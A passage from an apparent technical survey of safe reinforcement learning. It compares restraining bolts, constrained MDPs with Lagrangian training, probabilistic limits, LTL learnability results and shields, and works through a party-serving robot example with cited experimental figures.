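A violation can also be attractive because it ends the episode. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, is 20 steps from the last guest, and will earn 12 points for that delivery. Finishing the job gives it $12 - 20 = -8$. Breaking a rule that ends the episode on the next step gives it $-1$ before any penalty, so the violation is better if the penalty is less than 7. If the episode continued after the violation, the robot would gain nothing from it, because it would still have to make the delivery.

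A larger reward for the delivery removes this incentive only after the robot has learned about the reward. Suppose the delivery earns 30 points and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. A robot that has never found the guest expects to lose 200 points by wandering, so quitting looks better even with a penalty of 150. It may then settle on quitting and never discover the delivery reward. Pac-Man's scoring largely avoids this problem because an early death loses far more points than it saves in step penalties.

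Manganaris and colleagues compared their method with one that ends the episode at a violation and one that deducts 1,000 points for each unsafe step. After 5 million training steps, they tested the final policies on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. Their own method succeeded in 100% of test episodes, ending the episode in 4%, and the large penalty in none. The 4% is weak evidence against ending the episode, since that method also did badly on most tasks without a forbidden region. The large penalty's failure is more interesting, because the same method reached two goals in sequence in 99% of episodes when nothing was forbidden. An episode also counts as a failure if the agent stays safe but never reaches the goal, so the figures don't show how often the agent entered the region.

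An agent also cannot learn what to do after a violation if every violation ends the episode. The pacifist merchant, for example, would never learn to surrender its goods, because its episode would end as soon as it entered a dangerous area. Normative bolts avoid this by letting the episode continue.

### Training in a simulator

The usual solution is to train the agent in a simulator, as De Giacomo and colleagues do, so that violations waste only computing time. But the simulator has to reproduce the fluents, the agent's inputs and the relation between them. If every simulated minor sits at the same table, the robot learns to serve juice at that table and beer elsewhere. It may finish training without a violation in its last thousand episodes, but at a real party where one minor in five sits somewhere else, it will offer beer to that one. The bolt will detect the violation, but its penalty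 has no effect unless the robot is still learning, which requires it to explore among real guests.

Manganaris and colleagues avoided this problem with their robot arm by making the simulated cabinet match the real one exactly, and they left larger differences between simulation and reality to future work. Their safety rules concerned contact with a wall and a table, which a simulator can compute from positions. A guest's age is harder to simulate, because someone has to know beforehand how age relates to what the robot perceives.

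Software can also learn the simulator from data. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), four methods trained entirely inside a learned simulator, so they committed no violations in the actual environment during that training. A standard algorithm trained in the actual environment spent about 50,000 steps on grass it was supposed to avoid. That algorithm only maximized its return and was not trained to stay off the grass, so an agent with a penalty would probably have done better. Learned simulators are less reliable for rare violations, since they can hardly predict events missing from their data.

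### Exploring cautiously

Some methods let the agent explore in its real environment but keep it away from actions that look dangerous. An early example is the work of Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*. Their agent learns its task by Q-learning, with rewards from an automaton, while a second component estimates the risk of each action. This component starts with a rough model $\hat P$ of how the agent moves, and it can read the labels of all states within a few steps. It works backwards over these states:

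$$u_k(x) = \min_a \sum_{x'} \hat P(x,a,x')\,u_{k+1}(x')$$

At the horizon $H$, $u_H(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is safe and 0 if not. The value $u_0(x)$ then estimates the chance of staying safe for $H$ steps if the agent makes the worst possible choices. The risk of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$U(s,a) = 1 - \sum_{x'} \hat P(s,a,x')\,u_0(x')$$

The agent rules out actions whose risk reaches a set threshold. On its first visit to a state, it may take only the least risky of the remaining actions. As it revisits the state and the model improves, it may consider more actions, and the component looks fewer steps ahead.

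Hasanbeig and colleagues counted failures over all training episodes, with and without this precaution.

| Test | Training episodes | Failed without caution | Failed with caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid with a narrow bridge | 500 | 36.48% | 0% |
| Pac-Man with four ghosts | 20,000 | 52.69% | 10.77% |

In Pac-Man, caution reduced the number of failed episodes from about 10,500 to about 2,150. On the grid, it also cut learning time from 500 episodes to 170. The grid result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the team chose the risk threshold to suit the grid's actual slipperiness, which a designer would not normally know. The Pac-Man figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's text. According to the text, the agent without caution first won after 80,000 episodes, but the table implies thousands of wins in the first 20,000.

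To use this method at the party, the robot would have to know which nearby guests are minors before it served them, but the original bolt design does not give it this information.

Goodall and Belardinelli's method shows how much prior knowledge matters. Their agent learns a backup policy only to keep the automaton out of its violation states, and switches to it when its intended action is too risky. It can compute the risk from known transition probabilities or from ones estimated during training, or learn the risk directly without a model. The table shows results for a small version of Pac-Man with a target of 99% safe episodes. Penalized Q-learning, which subtracts a fixed penalty, is the closest to a restraining bolt.

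| Method | Safe episodes | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a penalty | 39.6% | 0.989 |
| Penalized Q-learning | 88.3% | 0.925 |
| Backup policy, no model | 89.4% | 0.912 |
| Backup policy, estimated probabilities | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Backup policy, known probabilities | 99.7% | 0.995 |

The backup policy was barely safer than a penalty when the agent had no model. With estimated probabilities, it came close to the safety target, but the agent achieved almost nothing. Only the agent with known probabilities did well on both safety and task performance. This was one of the harder environments tested, and in several others the agents without prior knowledge met the target.

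The guarantees differ in the same way. With known probabilities, the limit on risk holds from the first episode. With estimated ones, it holds once the agent has tried every action in every state a number of times on the order of

$$\left(\frac{H}{e}\right)^2 |S|\,\log\frac{|A|\,|S|}{\eta}$$

where $H$ is how many steps ahead the method looks, $e$ is the error it allows in the risk, and $\eta$ is the accepted chance that the estimates are wrong. For $H = 10$, $e = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.05$, 500 states and four actions, this comes to about 5 billion tries of each action in each state, before any constant factor. These include the dangerous actions, so the agent may have to commit many violations before the guarantee applies. Without a model, the guarantee holds only in the limit of endless training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also found that protection based on single estimated probabilities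 can fail.

Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a version with neural networks on the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The agent started without a model and learned one as it played. Its violation rate was 0.00025, compared with 0.0018 for the same learning algorithm without protection, and its score was no lower. But this version allows a 1% risk at every step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the formal guarantee does not cover it.

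### Counting violations over the whole of training

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) distinguishes the violations an agent commits during training from those its final policy is likely to commit. A good result on one does not imply a good result on the other. Goodall and Belardinelli's figures for the small Pac-Man game cover only the last 100 training episodes, so they do not show how many violations occurred earlier.

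*CAPSULE* (2026) counts violations over a million training steps, averaged over five runs. Its agents start with a model of their own movements, trained on recorded data. On a simulated hopping robot, they committed fewer violations than agents trained with any of the compared methods. TRPO-Lag, which trains under a cost limit, had the most violations and also earned more reward because it ignored the safety constraint. CAPSULE does not use an automaton, but a designer could report violations under a normative bolt in the same way, because each deduction the bolt makes marks one violation.

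A violation total is more useful when reported with when the violations occurred. Two of the exploration schedules above give 250 random violations each. If $\varepsilon$ falls to zero over the first 1,000 episodes, 90% of them occur by about episode 680. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.01, the 90% point comes at episode 9,000, and the agent is still breaking the rule when training ends. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the 90% point for its own algorithm and finds that violations become much rarer late in training. It gives no counts for the methods it compares against, so readers cannot tell how many violations the algorithm prevented.

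Some measures of total violations let episodes below the limit offset those above it. Suppose a designer allows 0.1 expected violations per episode, and the agent's policy alternates between 0 and 0.2. The average equals the limit, so the "soft" total of excess violations is zero. The "hard" total adds up the excess only from episodes above the limit and reaches 50 after 1,000 episodes. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) warns that the soft total can be zero while the hard total grows with the number of episodes, and that controlling either total does not make each training episode safe.

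Methods that block actions can reduce violations to zero, given the right knowledge. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires either the transition probabilities that matter for safety or an upper bound on the risk computed from experience. In the second case, violations can occur only while the agent gathers that experience. None occur if the designer already has a policy that stays safe even when it sometimes acts at random, but such a policy may be hard to find for a rule the agent has not yet learned.

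## Treating violations as a cost with a limit

With a penalty weight, the designer chooses how much reward each violation subtracts, and the number of violations then depends on how the agent maximizes its total reward. Designers often find it easier to state how many violations are acceptable. The host might tolerate an average of 0.05 wrongly served drinks per party, or one in every twenty parties, without knowing which penalty would produce that rate. A constrained MDP takes the acceptable number as an input.

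### The constrained MDP

Each transition in a constrained MDP has a cost as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total task reward, $J_C$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit. The cost does not change the task reward and only rules out policies that exceed the limit. If there are several rules, each can have its own cost and limit.

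The violation automaton from a normative bolt can supply the cost. At each step where the bolt would deduct a penalty, the cost is 1:

$$C(q,\ell) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta(q,\ell) \text{ is an accepting (violating) state} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the resets described earlier, the total cost of an episode is the number of violations. The agent needs the automaton state as an input, as it does with a restraining bolt.

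Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, defined costs in this way. One of their rules forbids dithering, which means moving left, right, left, right or the reverse. A translation function turns each action into a symbol, $\ell$ for left or $r$ for right, and the automaton looks for the pattern

$$.^{*}\big((\ell r)^2 \,|\, (r\ell)^2\big)$$

After left, right, left, another move to the right costs 1. After two moves to the left, it costs nothing.

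If the designer knows the transition probabilities, no learning is necessary. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, note that the problem is then a linear program. Its variables $x(q,s,a)$ are the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $(q,s)$. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, and further linear constraints ensure that the agent leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives. The solution gives the policy directly:

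$$\pi(a \mid q,s) = \frac{x(q,s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(q,s,a')}$$

### Why the best policy may be a mixture

Suppose the robot has two policies. The risky one earns 10 and commits one violation with probability 0.2, while the safe one earns 6 and never commits any. The limit is 0.05. If the robot uses the risky policy in a fraction $m$ of episodes, its expected cost is $0.2m$, so $m$ can be at most 0.25. The best mixture therefore earns

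$$0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 6 = 7$$

A fixed penalty $r$ cannot single out this mixture. The risky policy is worth $10 - 0.2r$ and the safe one 6. If $r$ is below 20, the robot always takes the risk and commits four times as many violations as the limit allows. If $r$ is above 20, it never takes the risk and earns one point less reward than it could within the limit. At exactly 20, both policies and all their mixtures are worth 6, so the robot has no reason to prefer the right mixture.

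The number 20 is the Lagrange multiplier of the problem. The Lagrangian combines reward and constraint in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

For a given $\lambda$, the best the robot can do is $\max(6,\,10 - 0.2\lambda) + 0.05\lambda$. This falls from 10 at $\lambda = 0$ to a minimum of 7 at $\lambda = 20$, which equals the reward of the best mixture, and then rises. The multiplier at the minimum, 20, is also the rate at which the reward grows as the limit is raised. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 lets the robot use the risky policy 30% of the time and earn 7.2, a gain of $20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$.

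The robot can carry out the mixture by picking one of the two policies at random before each party, or it can use a single policy that randomizes at each step. Averaging the numbers $x(q,s,a)$ of the two policies gives such a policy, with the same expected reward and cost as the mixture. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) give a similar example in *ProSh*, where the best policy takes a costly action half the time, and a component that blocked the action altogether would rule that policy out. They also point out that if reward and cost have different discount factors, the best policy may need to remember more than the current state.

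### How Lagrangian training finds the penalty

The designer rarely knows the multiplier in advance. Lagrangian methods adjust it during training, in effect running a normative bolt with a variable penalty weight. After each round of learning, they compare the measured cost $\hat J_C$ with the limit and update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

In the example, let $\alpha = 10$, and suppose the robot finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$ every time and plays safe when two policies tie. While it uses the risky policy, each update raises $\lambda$ by $10 \times 0.15 = 1.5$. Starting from zero, this takes 14 updates to pass 20, and the robot exceeds the limit throughout. Then the following cycle begins:

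| Penalty $\lambda$ | Policy | Violations per episode | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | risky | 0.2 | +1.5 |
| 21.0 | safe | 0 | −0.5 |
| 20.5 | safe | 0 | −0.5 |
| 20.0 | safe (tie) | 0 | −0.5 |

The robot uses the risky policy in one round out of four, so on average it behaves exactly like the best mixture. But at any moment it has either the risky policy or the safe one, and the host gets whichever it has when training stops. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps $\lambda$ closer to 20, but the policy still switches.

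Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain that the usual guarantees have the same gap. They hold on average for a policy drawn at random from all those produced in training, but a single draw may far exceed the limit. Storing every policy also takes a lot of memory, so practitioners normally deploy the last one, which the guarantees do not cover.

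Neural networks respond to a new penalty only gradually, which adds another source of oscillation. The penalty keeps rising while the agent's cost is above the limit, overshoots, and then takes time to come down after the agent has become too cautious. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), two agents shared control of a simulated four-legged robot. Their cost was zero after 100,000 steps, exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 steps, and then fell back below it. Stopping training at 800,000 steps would have produced a policy that broke the constraint.

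The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel reduced such swings in 2020 by treating the adjustment of the multiplier as a control problem. The ordinary update only accumulates past excesses, while theirs also responds to the present excess and how fast it is changing, so the penalty can start to fall before the cost drops below the limit.

Lu and colleagues add a quadratic term instead. For policies near the limit, the agent then maximizes

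$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big) - \frac{\beta}{2}\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)^2$$

With $\lambda = 20$ and $\beta = 100$, the safe policy scores 6.875, the risky one 5.875 and the one-quarter mixture 7, which breaks the tie and makes the mixture the only best choice. Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of both the best reward and the limit after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, if the agent solves each round accurately enough. They show how to solve the rounds that accurately for policies stored as tables and for one simple kind of parametric policy. With neural networks, which the proof does not cover, their method performed about as well as standard methods.

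### Tests with automaton costs

Quint and colleagues tested automaton constraints in Safety Gym, where simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. They trained agents using PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier and a limit of 25 on the expected cost of an episode. The automaton tracked the distance to the nearest hazard in ten levels, and half of the agents received its state as an input. The table shows four of the twelve environments, with all figures relative to an unconstrained PPO agent. "Violations" covers the last 25 training episodes, and "training cost" covers all of training.

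| Environment | Automaton state | Return | Violations | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Push1 | yes | 0.549 | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| Point-Push1 | no | 0.692 | 0.496 | 0.543 |
| Point-Push2 | yes | 0.938 | 0.173 | 0.148 |
| Point-Push2 | no | 0.670 | 0.295 | 0.258 |
| Car-Push2 | yes | 0.256 | 0.086 | 0.124 |
| Car-Push2 | no | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.202 |
| Car-Button2 | yes | 0.031 | 0.147 | 0.076 |
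| Car-Button2 | no | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.078 |

The automaton state lowered the training cost in 11 of the 12 environments, lowered the final violations in nine, and raised the return in seven. Quint and colleagues write that the agents with the automaton state were better on both cost and return in six environments. That count matches the cost over all of training, but only four environments improved on both return and the final policy's violations. The figures are relative, so they don't show which agents stayed under the limit of 25.

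These robots already sense the hazards, so the automaton added no information and only presented the distance in a simpler form. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about rules that depend on the past or on hidden features.

Quint's team also tried to make the cost less sparse. Their automaton states have a potential that rises as a violation comes nearer:

$$\Phi(q) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{T(q)/T_0}$$

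$T(q)$ is the average number of steps from $q$ to the next violation, estimated from the agent's own runs. $T_0$ is the episode length divided by the limit, so it is 40 for a 1,000-step episode with a limit of 25. A state 40 steps from a violation has a potential of 0.5, a state 10 steps away has 0.84, and a state 200 steps away has 0.03. The agent incurs an extra cost for moving closer to a violation and gets it back for moving away. This improved the return for a given cost only when the agents were under little pressure to comply.

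Shaping also needs more care with a cost than with a reward. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, the shaping terms lower every episode's discounted cost by the same multiple of $\Phi(q_0)$. An equal shift in every policy's reward would leave their ranking unchanged, but this shift in cost loosens the limit $d$. A designer should therefore compare the unshaped cost with $d$.

In their other experiments, Quint and colleagues used fixed penalties. In one, they penalized a simulated running robot for dithering with its joints. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest value, violations fell from 81 to 17 per episode, while the reward rose from 1,459 to 2,524 and then dropped to 639. A limit can be more convenient because, with a fixed penalty, a designer who wanted at most 50 violations per episode would have to find the right value by trial.

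*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent combination of temporal rules and Lagrangian training. Its automata detect events such as a simulated car colliding or leaving its lane, and each violation adds a weighted cost. The car receives the automaton state along with its other inputs.

| Agent | Cost limit | Cost reached | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
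|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | – | – | 0.262 | 1.3% |
| Temporal rules, strict | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.143 | 7.7% |
| Temporal rules, relaxed | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.170 | 23.6% |

The strict agent had the lowest collision rate but exceeded its limit more than twelvefold. Its multiplier ended at only 0.03, so 100,000 training steps may have been too few for the penalty to become effective. With three runs per method, the collision rates varied too much to rank the methods firmly. The strict agent's rate was 0.143, with a spread of 0.110. None of the cars drove even a quarter of the route.

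Zhang and colleagues prove that their training settles near a stationary point on average. But one of their bounds includes the largest amount by which any policy could exceed the limit, and further training does not shrink that term. The theorem therefore does not show that the cost ends up below the limit.

### Average, probability or every run

A limit on the expected number of violations allows them to cluster. If one robot commits a single violation in 5% of episodes and another commits ten violations in 0.5% of episodes, both average 0.05 per episode. A host who mainly wants few parties with any violation would prefer the second robot. Writing $N$ for the number of violations in an episode, a designer can choose among three kinds of limit:

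| Limit | Formula | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count | $\mathbb{E}[N] \le d$ | How violations are spread over episodes |
| Probability of any violation | $P(N \ge 1) \le \delta$ | How many follow the first one |
| Every run | $P(N \le d) = 1$ | Whether any policy can meet it |

The methods of Quint, Zhang and Lu and their colleagues all address the expected count of violations, $\mathbb{E}[N]$. Limiting this count also gives some control over the probability of any violation, since $P(N \ge 1)$ is never larger than $\mathbb{E}[N]$. But Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent. An agent that commits 20 violations in one episode out of a hundred meets a 5% limit on the probability but exceeds a limit of 0.05 on the expected count. Discounting further weakens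 the link between count and probability. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy can keep its expected discounted count at 0.05 and still break the rule at step 20 with probability 0.41.

An automaton makes it easy to limit the probability of a violation directly. The designer removes the reset, so the automaton stays in its violating state, and assigns a cost of 1 only when it first enters that state. The expected cost is then the probability of at least one violation, and any method for constrained MDPs can be used to limit it. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses a similar enlargement of the state to turn a limit on this probability into a constrained MDP. However, after the first violation the agent has no incentive to obey for the rest of the episode, which is the problem resets were meant to solve. A designer who cares about both the probability of any violation and the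 expected number of violations can set a limit on each.

Some constraints allow a certain amount of damage and limit the probability of exceeding it. For these, Lu and Yi add the remaining budget $b$ to the state. The probability of overspending from time $h$ on then follows from the next step:

$$u(s,b,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\;u\big(s',\, b - c(s,a),\, h+1\big)$$

In their full version, they discount the costs, round them upwards, and use the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. They prove that the samples needed are on the order of

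$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{1}{\rho^2} + \left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated loss of reward and $\rho$ a safety margin in the violation probability. No algorithm can do much better. For 500 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, this comes to 400 million before constants and logarithms. Lu and Yi also assume that the learner can sample any action in any state and has a solver for the remaining planning problem, which may itself be very hard.

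Limits that hold on every run give the most predictable behaviour. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can repeatedly go left, gaining one unit of reward and doing one unit of damage each time, or go right and end the run. If damage can't exceed 5 units on any run, the agent goes left exactly five times. If only the average damage is limited to 5 units and the agent has no memory, it goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 units of reward on average, but the second does no damage in one run out of six and more than 10 units in 13% of runs. An agent that counts its moves could meet both limits without losing reward, but the limit on average damage gives it no reason to.

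*Saute RL* (2022) enforces such limits by adding the remaining budget to the state and making the cost infinite once the agent exceeds the budget. Training requires a large finite cost instead, which only approximates the guarantee. With a budget of zero, the robot in the example with two policies would have to play safe and earn 6 instead of 7. If every policy carried some risk, as with the car in the garage, no policy that does the task would meet the limit.

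### Staying under the limit while learning

Ordinary Lagrangian training starts with a low penalty and breaks the limit until the penalty catches up. In 2025, Mestres and colleagues introduced an update that is meant to stay within the limit from the start, and in November 2026 they extended it to limits on probability and to the biased estimates that algorithms such as PPO use. Let $g(\theta)$ be the amount by which a policy with parameters $\theta$ exceeds its limit, which is negative for a safe policy. The update takes the direction $u$ closest to the one that improves reward fastest, among those that satisfy

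$$\nabla g(\theta)\cdot u + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert u\rVert^2 \le -\kappa\, g(\theta)$$

The constants $\beta$ and $\kappa$ control how cautious the updates are. With a step size of $h$, each update can close at most a fraction $h\kappa$ of the gap between the violation probability and its limit. If $h\kappa = 0.1$ and the violation probability is 0.03 below the limit, the next policy's is still at least 0.027 below it. With the same $h\kappa$, an agent that starts above the limit reduces the excess by at least a tenth per update.

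This calculation assumes that the agent knows $g$ and its gradient exactly. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the agent estimates them from episodes, its policies stay within a small margin of the limit throughout training, with high probability. The margin depends on the bias of the estimates and on the number of episodes per update. For a policy with 1,000 parameters whose gradient estimates never exceed 1 in any component, the formula requires about 364 million episodes before each update to achieve a sampling error of 0.01 with 95% confidence over 1,000 updates.

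In practice, Mestres's team used far rougher estimates, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not meet all the theorem's assumptions. Policies trained in simulation still worked on a humanoid robot and on a small drone that had to avoid collisions, without further training. The constraint can be any bounded function of a whole trajectory, so it could use an automaton's accept-or-reject result for an episode, though none of these experiments used an automaton.

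### Temporal goals that finite data cannot settle

All the limits above concern episodes that end or costs that discounting makes negligible after some time. LTL formulas about endless runs are harder. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, look for the policy with the highest task reward among those most likely to satisfy such a formula. They replace the satisfaction probability with a reward $V$ for repeatedly reaching the automaton's accepting states, and the agent maximizes task reward plus $\lambda V$. They prove that a fixed weight is enough if

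$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the gap in $V$ between the best policies and all others. For task rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a gap of 0.05, the weight must exceed 2,000. The gap is usually unknown, so Shah and colleagues tune the weight by hand.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that no algorithm can guarantee success on such goals in every environment. They define success as "probably approximately correct" learning. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the algorithm must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not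 on the unknown transition probabilities.

The core of the proof is a small example. An agent waits in a state with two actions. One leads to a goal with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, and the other leads to a trap in the same way. The agent doesn't know which is which. Until it has seen one of them take effect, it can only guess, and the chance that it sees nothing in $N$ tries is $(1-p)^N$. To succeed with probability $1-\delta$, it therefore needs at least

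$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

tries. For $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 160 if $p$ is 0.01 and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough. The same holds for "eventually reach the goal" and for "never enter the trap", and Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL formula that no fixed number of steps can decide.

The result does not apply to formulas that can be decided in a fixed number of steps, such as "the tray stays free of nuts for the next 100 steps". On an endless run, the wrong action is certain to lead to the trap. But if $p$ is one in a million and only 200 steps count, it leads there with a probability of 0.0002, so a mistake hardly matters.

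A designer can also avoid the limits of Yang's theorem by knowing more about the environment, such as a lower bound on its transition probabilities. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, give guarantees for both satisfaction and cost when the learner can sample any transition at will. Yang's theorem also covers such learners, so such guarantees must rest on further assumptions about the environment.

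Another approach is to change the goal. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews methods that turn an LTL formula into automaton rewards with extra parameters, such as a discount factor. The learned policy becomes optimal for the formula itself only in a limit that the parameters never reach.

A bolt is learnable if its episodes have a fixed maximum length, because every LTLf or LDLf rule is then decided by the end of the episode. If the host's parties always end by midnight, the robot can in principle learn "never serve alcohol to a minor" to any chosen accuracy from a finite number of parties, provided its inputs contain the information it needs.

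## Blocking forbidden actions: shields and action masks

A shield restricts which actions the agent can carry out, so it can prevent even the first violation, whereas bolts and cost limits change which actions the agent prefers. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. They build a shield from two automata. One tracks the rule, as in a bolt. The other, called an abstraction, describes the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. Before training starts, software combines the two to identify which actions could lead to a violation.

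### Solving a small game by hand

Suppose the party has four cells in a row: the hall, two passage cells and the kitchen. The host doesn't want the robot to block the passage for more than two steps in a row. With $b$ for "the robot is in the passage", the rule is

$$\Box\lnot\big(b \land \bigcirc(b \land \bigcirc b)\big)$$

Its automaton counts the robot's consecutive steps in the passage and registers a violation when the count reaches three. The robot can move left, move right or wait. In the abstraction, every move always succeeds except the one from the second passage cell into the kitchen. If somebody is standing in the doorway, the robot stays where it is. It cannot check the doorway before it moves.

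Alshiekh and colleagues treat such a situation as a game in which the environment is an opponent that picks the worst possible outcome. The winning region $W$ is the set of combined states from which the robot can avoid a violation forever. To find it, software starts with the set $W_0$ of all states in which the rule is unbroken and repeatedly removes those from which every action might lead out of the set:

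$$W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_i \,\}$$

Six combinations of cell and count can occur here without a violation. The first round removes the state where the agent is in the second passage cell with a count of two. From there, waiting or going left leads to a third step in the passage, as does going right if the doorway is blocked. In the second round, every remaining state has an action that keeps the agent inside the set, so the calculation ends and the remaining states form the winning region. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this region.

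| Cell | Steps in passage | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | wait, right | – |
| First passage cell | 1 | left, wait | right |
| First passage cell | 2 | left | wait, right |
| Second passage cell | 1 | left | wait, right |
| Kitchen | 0 | wait, left | – |

The shield stops the robot at the first passage cell, two steps before any violation could occur. The robot can go from the kitchen to the hall but never the other way, however rarely somebody stands in the doorway. If the doorway were always free in the abstraction, all six states would be winning and the robot could pass, but it would break the rule the first time it met somebody there.

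Alshiekh's example is a hot-water tank that must neither reach 100 litres nor run dry. It loses up to 1 litre per second and gains 1 to 2 while the inlet valve is open, and the controller has to keep each valve setting for three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and solving it gives two limits that the designer did not have to work out. The controller may not open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, or close it below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow can remove 3.

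### What the guarantee depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield never breaks the rule during or after training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation that later choices could not reliably prevent.

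Both results assume that the abstraction includes everything that can happen. If something happens that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state. Every action is winning there, so the shield allows everything from then on. A better design would raise an alarm or switch to a cautious fallback at that point.

The shield's sensors must also detect the relevant facts correctly before the robot acts. A bolt can detect the violation once a minor is holding a glass of wine, but a shield has to detect that the person is a minor before the robot hands over the glass.

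Finally, the winning region must contain the starting state. If every route to the market crosses a dangerous area, the merchant cannot both arrive before sunset and stay out of danger, so no shield exists for the two rules together. A shield does exist for the danger rule alone, because the merchant can safely stay at home forever. The self-driving car in its garage is in the same position if its abstraction includes a possible collision on every trip.

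Blocking also works only for rules that a trace breaks at a specific moment. A shield can stop the robot from serving Anna a second drink, but it can't make the robot serve her a first drink if the rule sets no deadline.

### Filtering before the choice or correcting after it

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with a trained agent whose policy is fixed.

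When a shield corrects an action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn about the action it proposed. Suppose the robot in the first passage cell proposes "right" and the shield makes it wait. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest two options. The agent can record a punishment for "right", so that it learns to avoid the move without ever having made it. Or it can assign "right" the reward it received for waiting, in which case it may keep proposing the move forever. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. The agent then learns about all the rejected actions in a single step.

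The usual convergence proofs require the agent to observe the shield's state as well as its own. Alshiekh and colleagues say that the agent needs only its own state in the post-posed version, but their convergence argument does not cover that version in general. If a robot observes only its cell, choosing "wait" in the first passage cell sometimes makes it wait and sometimes, when the shield corrects the action, makes it go left.

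In a test on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and was not punished for the shield's corrections found the shortest route. Agents that submitted one action at a time, or that were punished, settled on worse routes. Adding a penalty to a shield can therefore reduce reward without preventing any further violations.

### When some risk is acceptable

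A classical shield blocks every action that might end badly, even with a probability of one in a million. Probabilistic shields tolerate some risk. An early version, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), looked ten steps ahead in Pac-Man. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ the lowest it can achieve after action $a$. The usual design, called a $\delta$-shield, allows $a$ if

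$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s)$$

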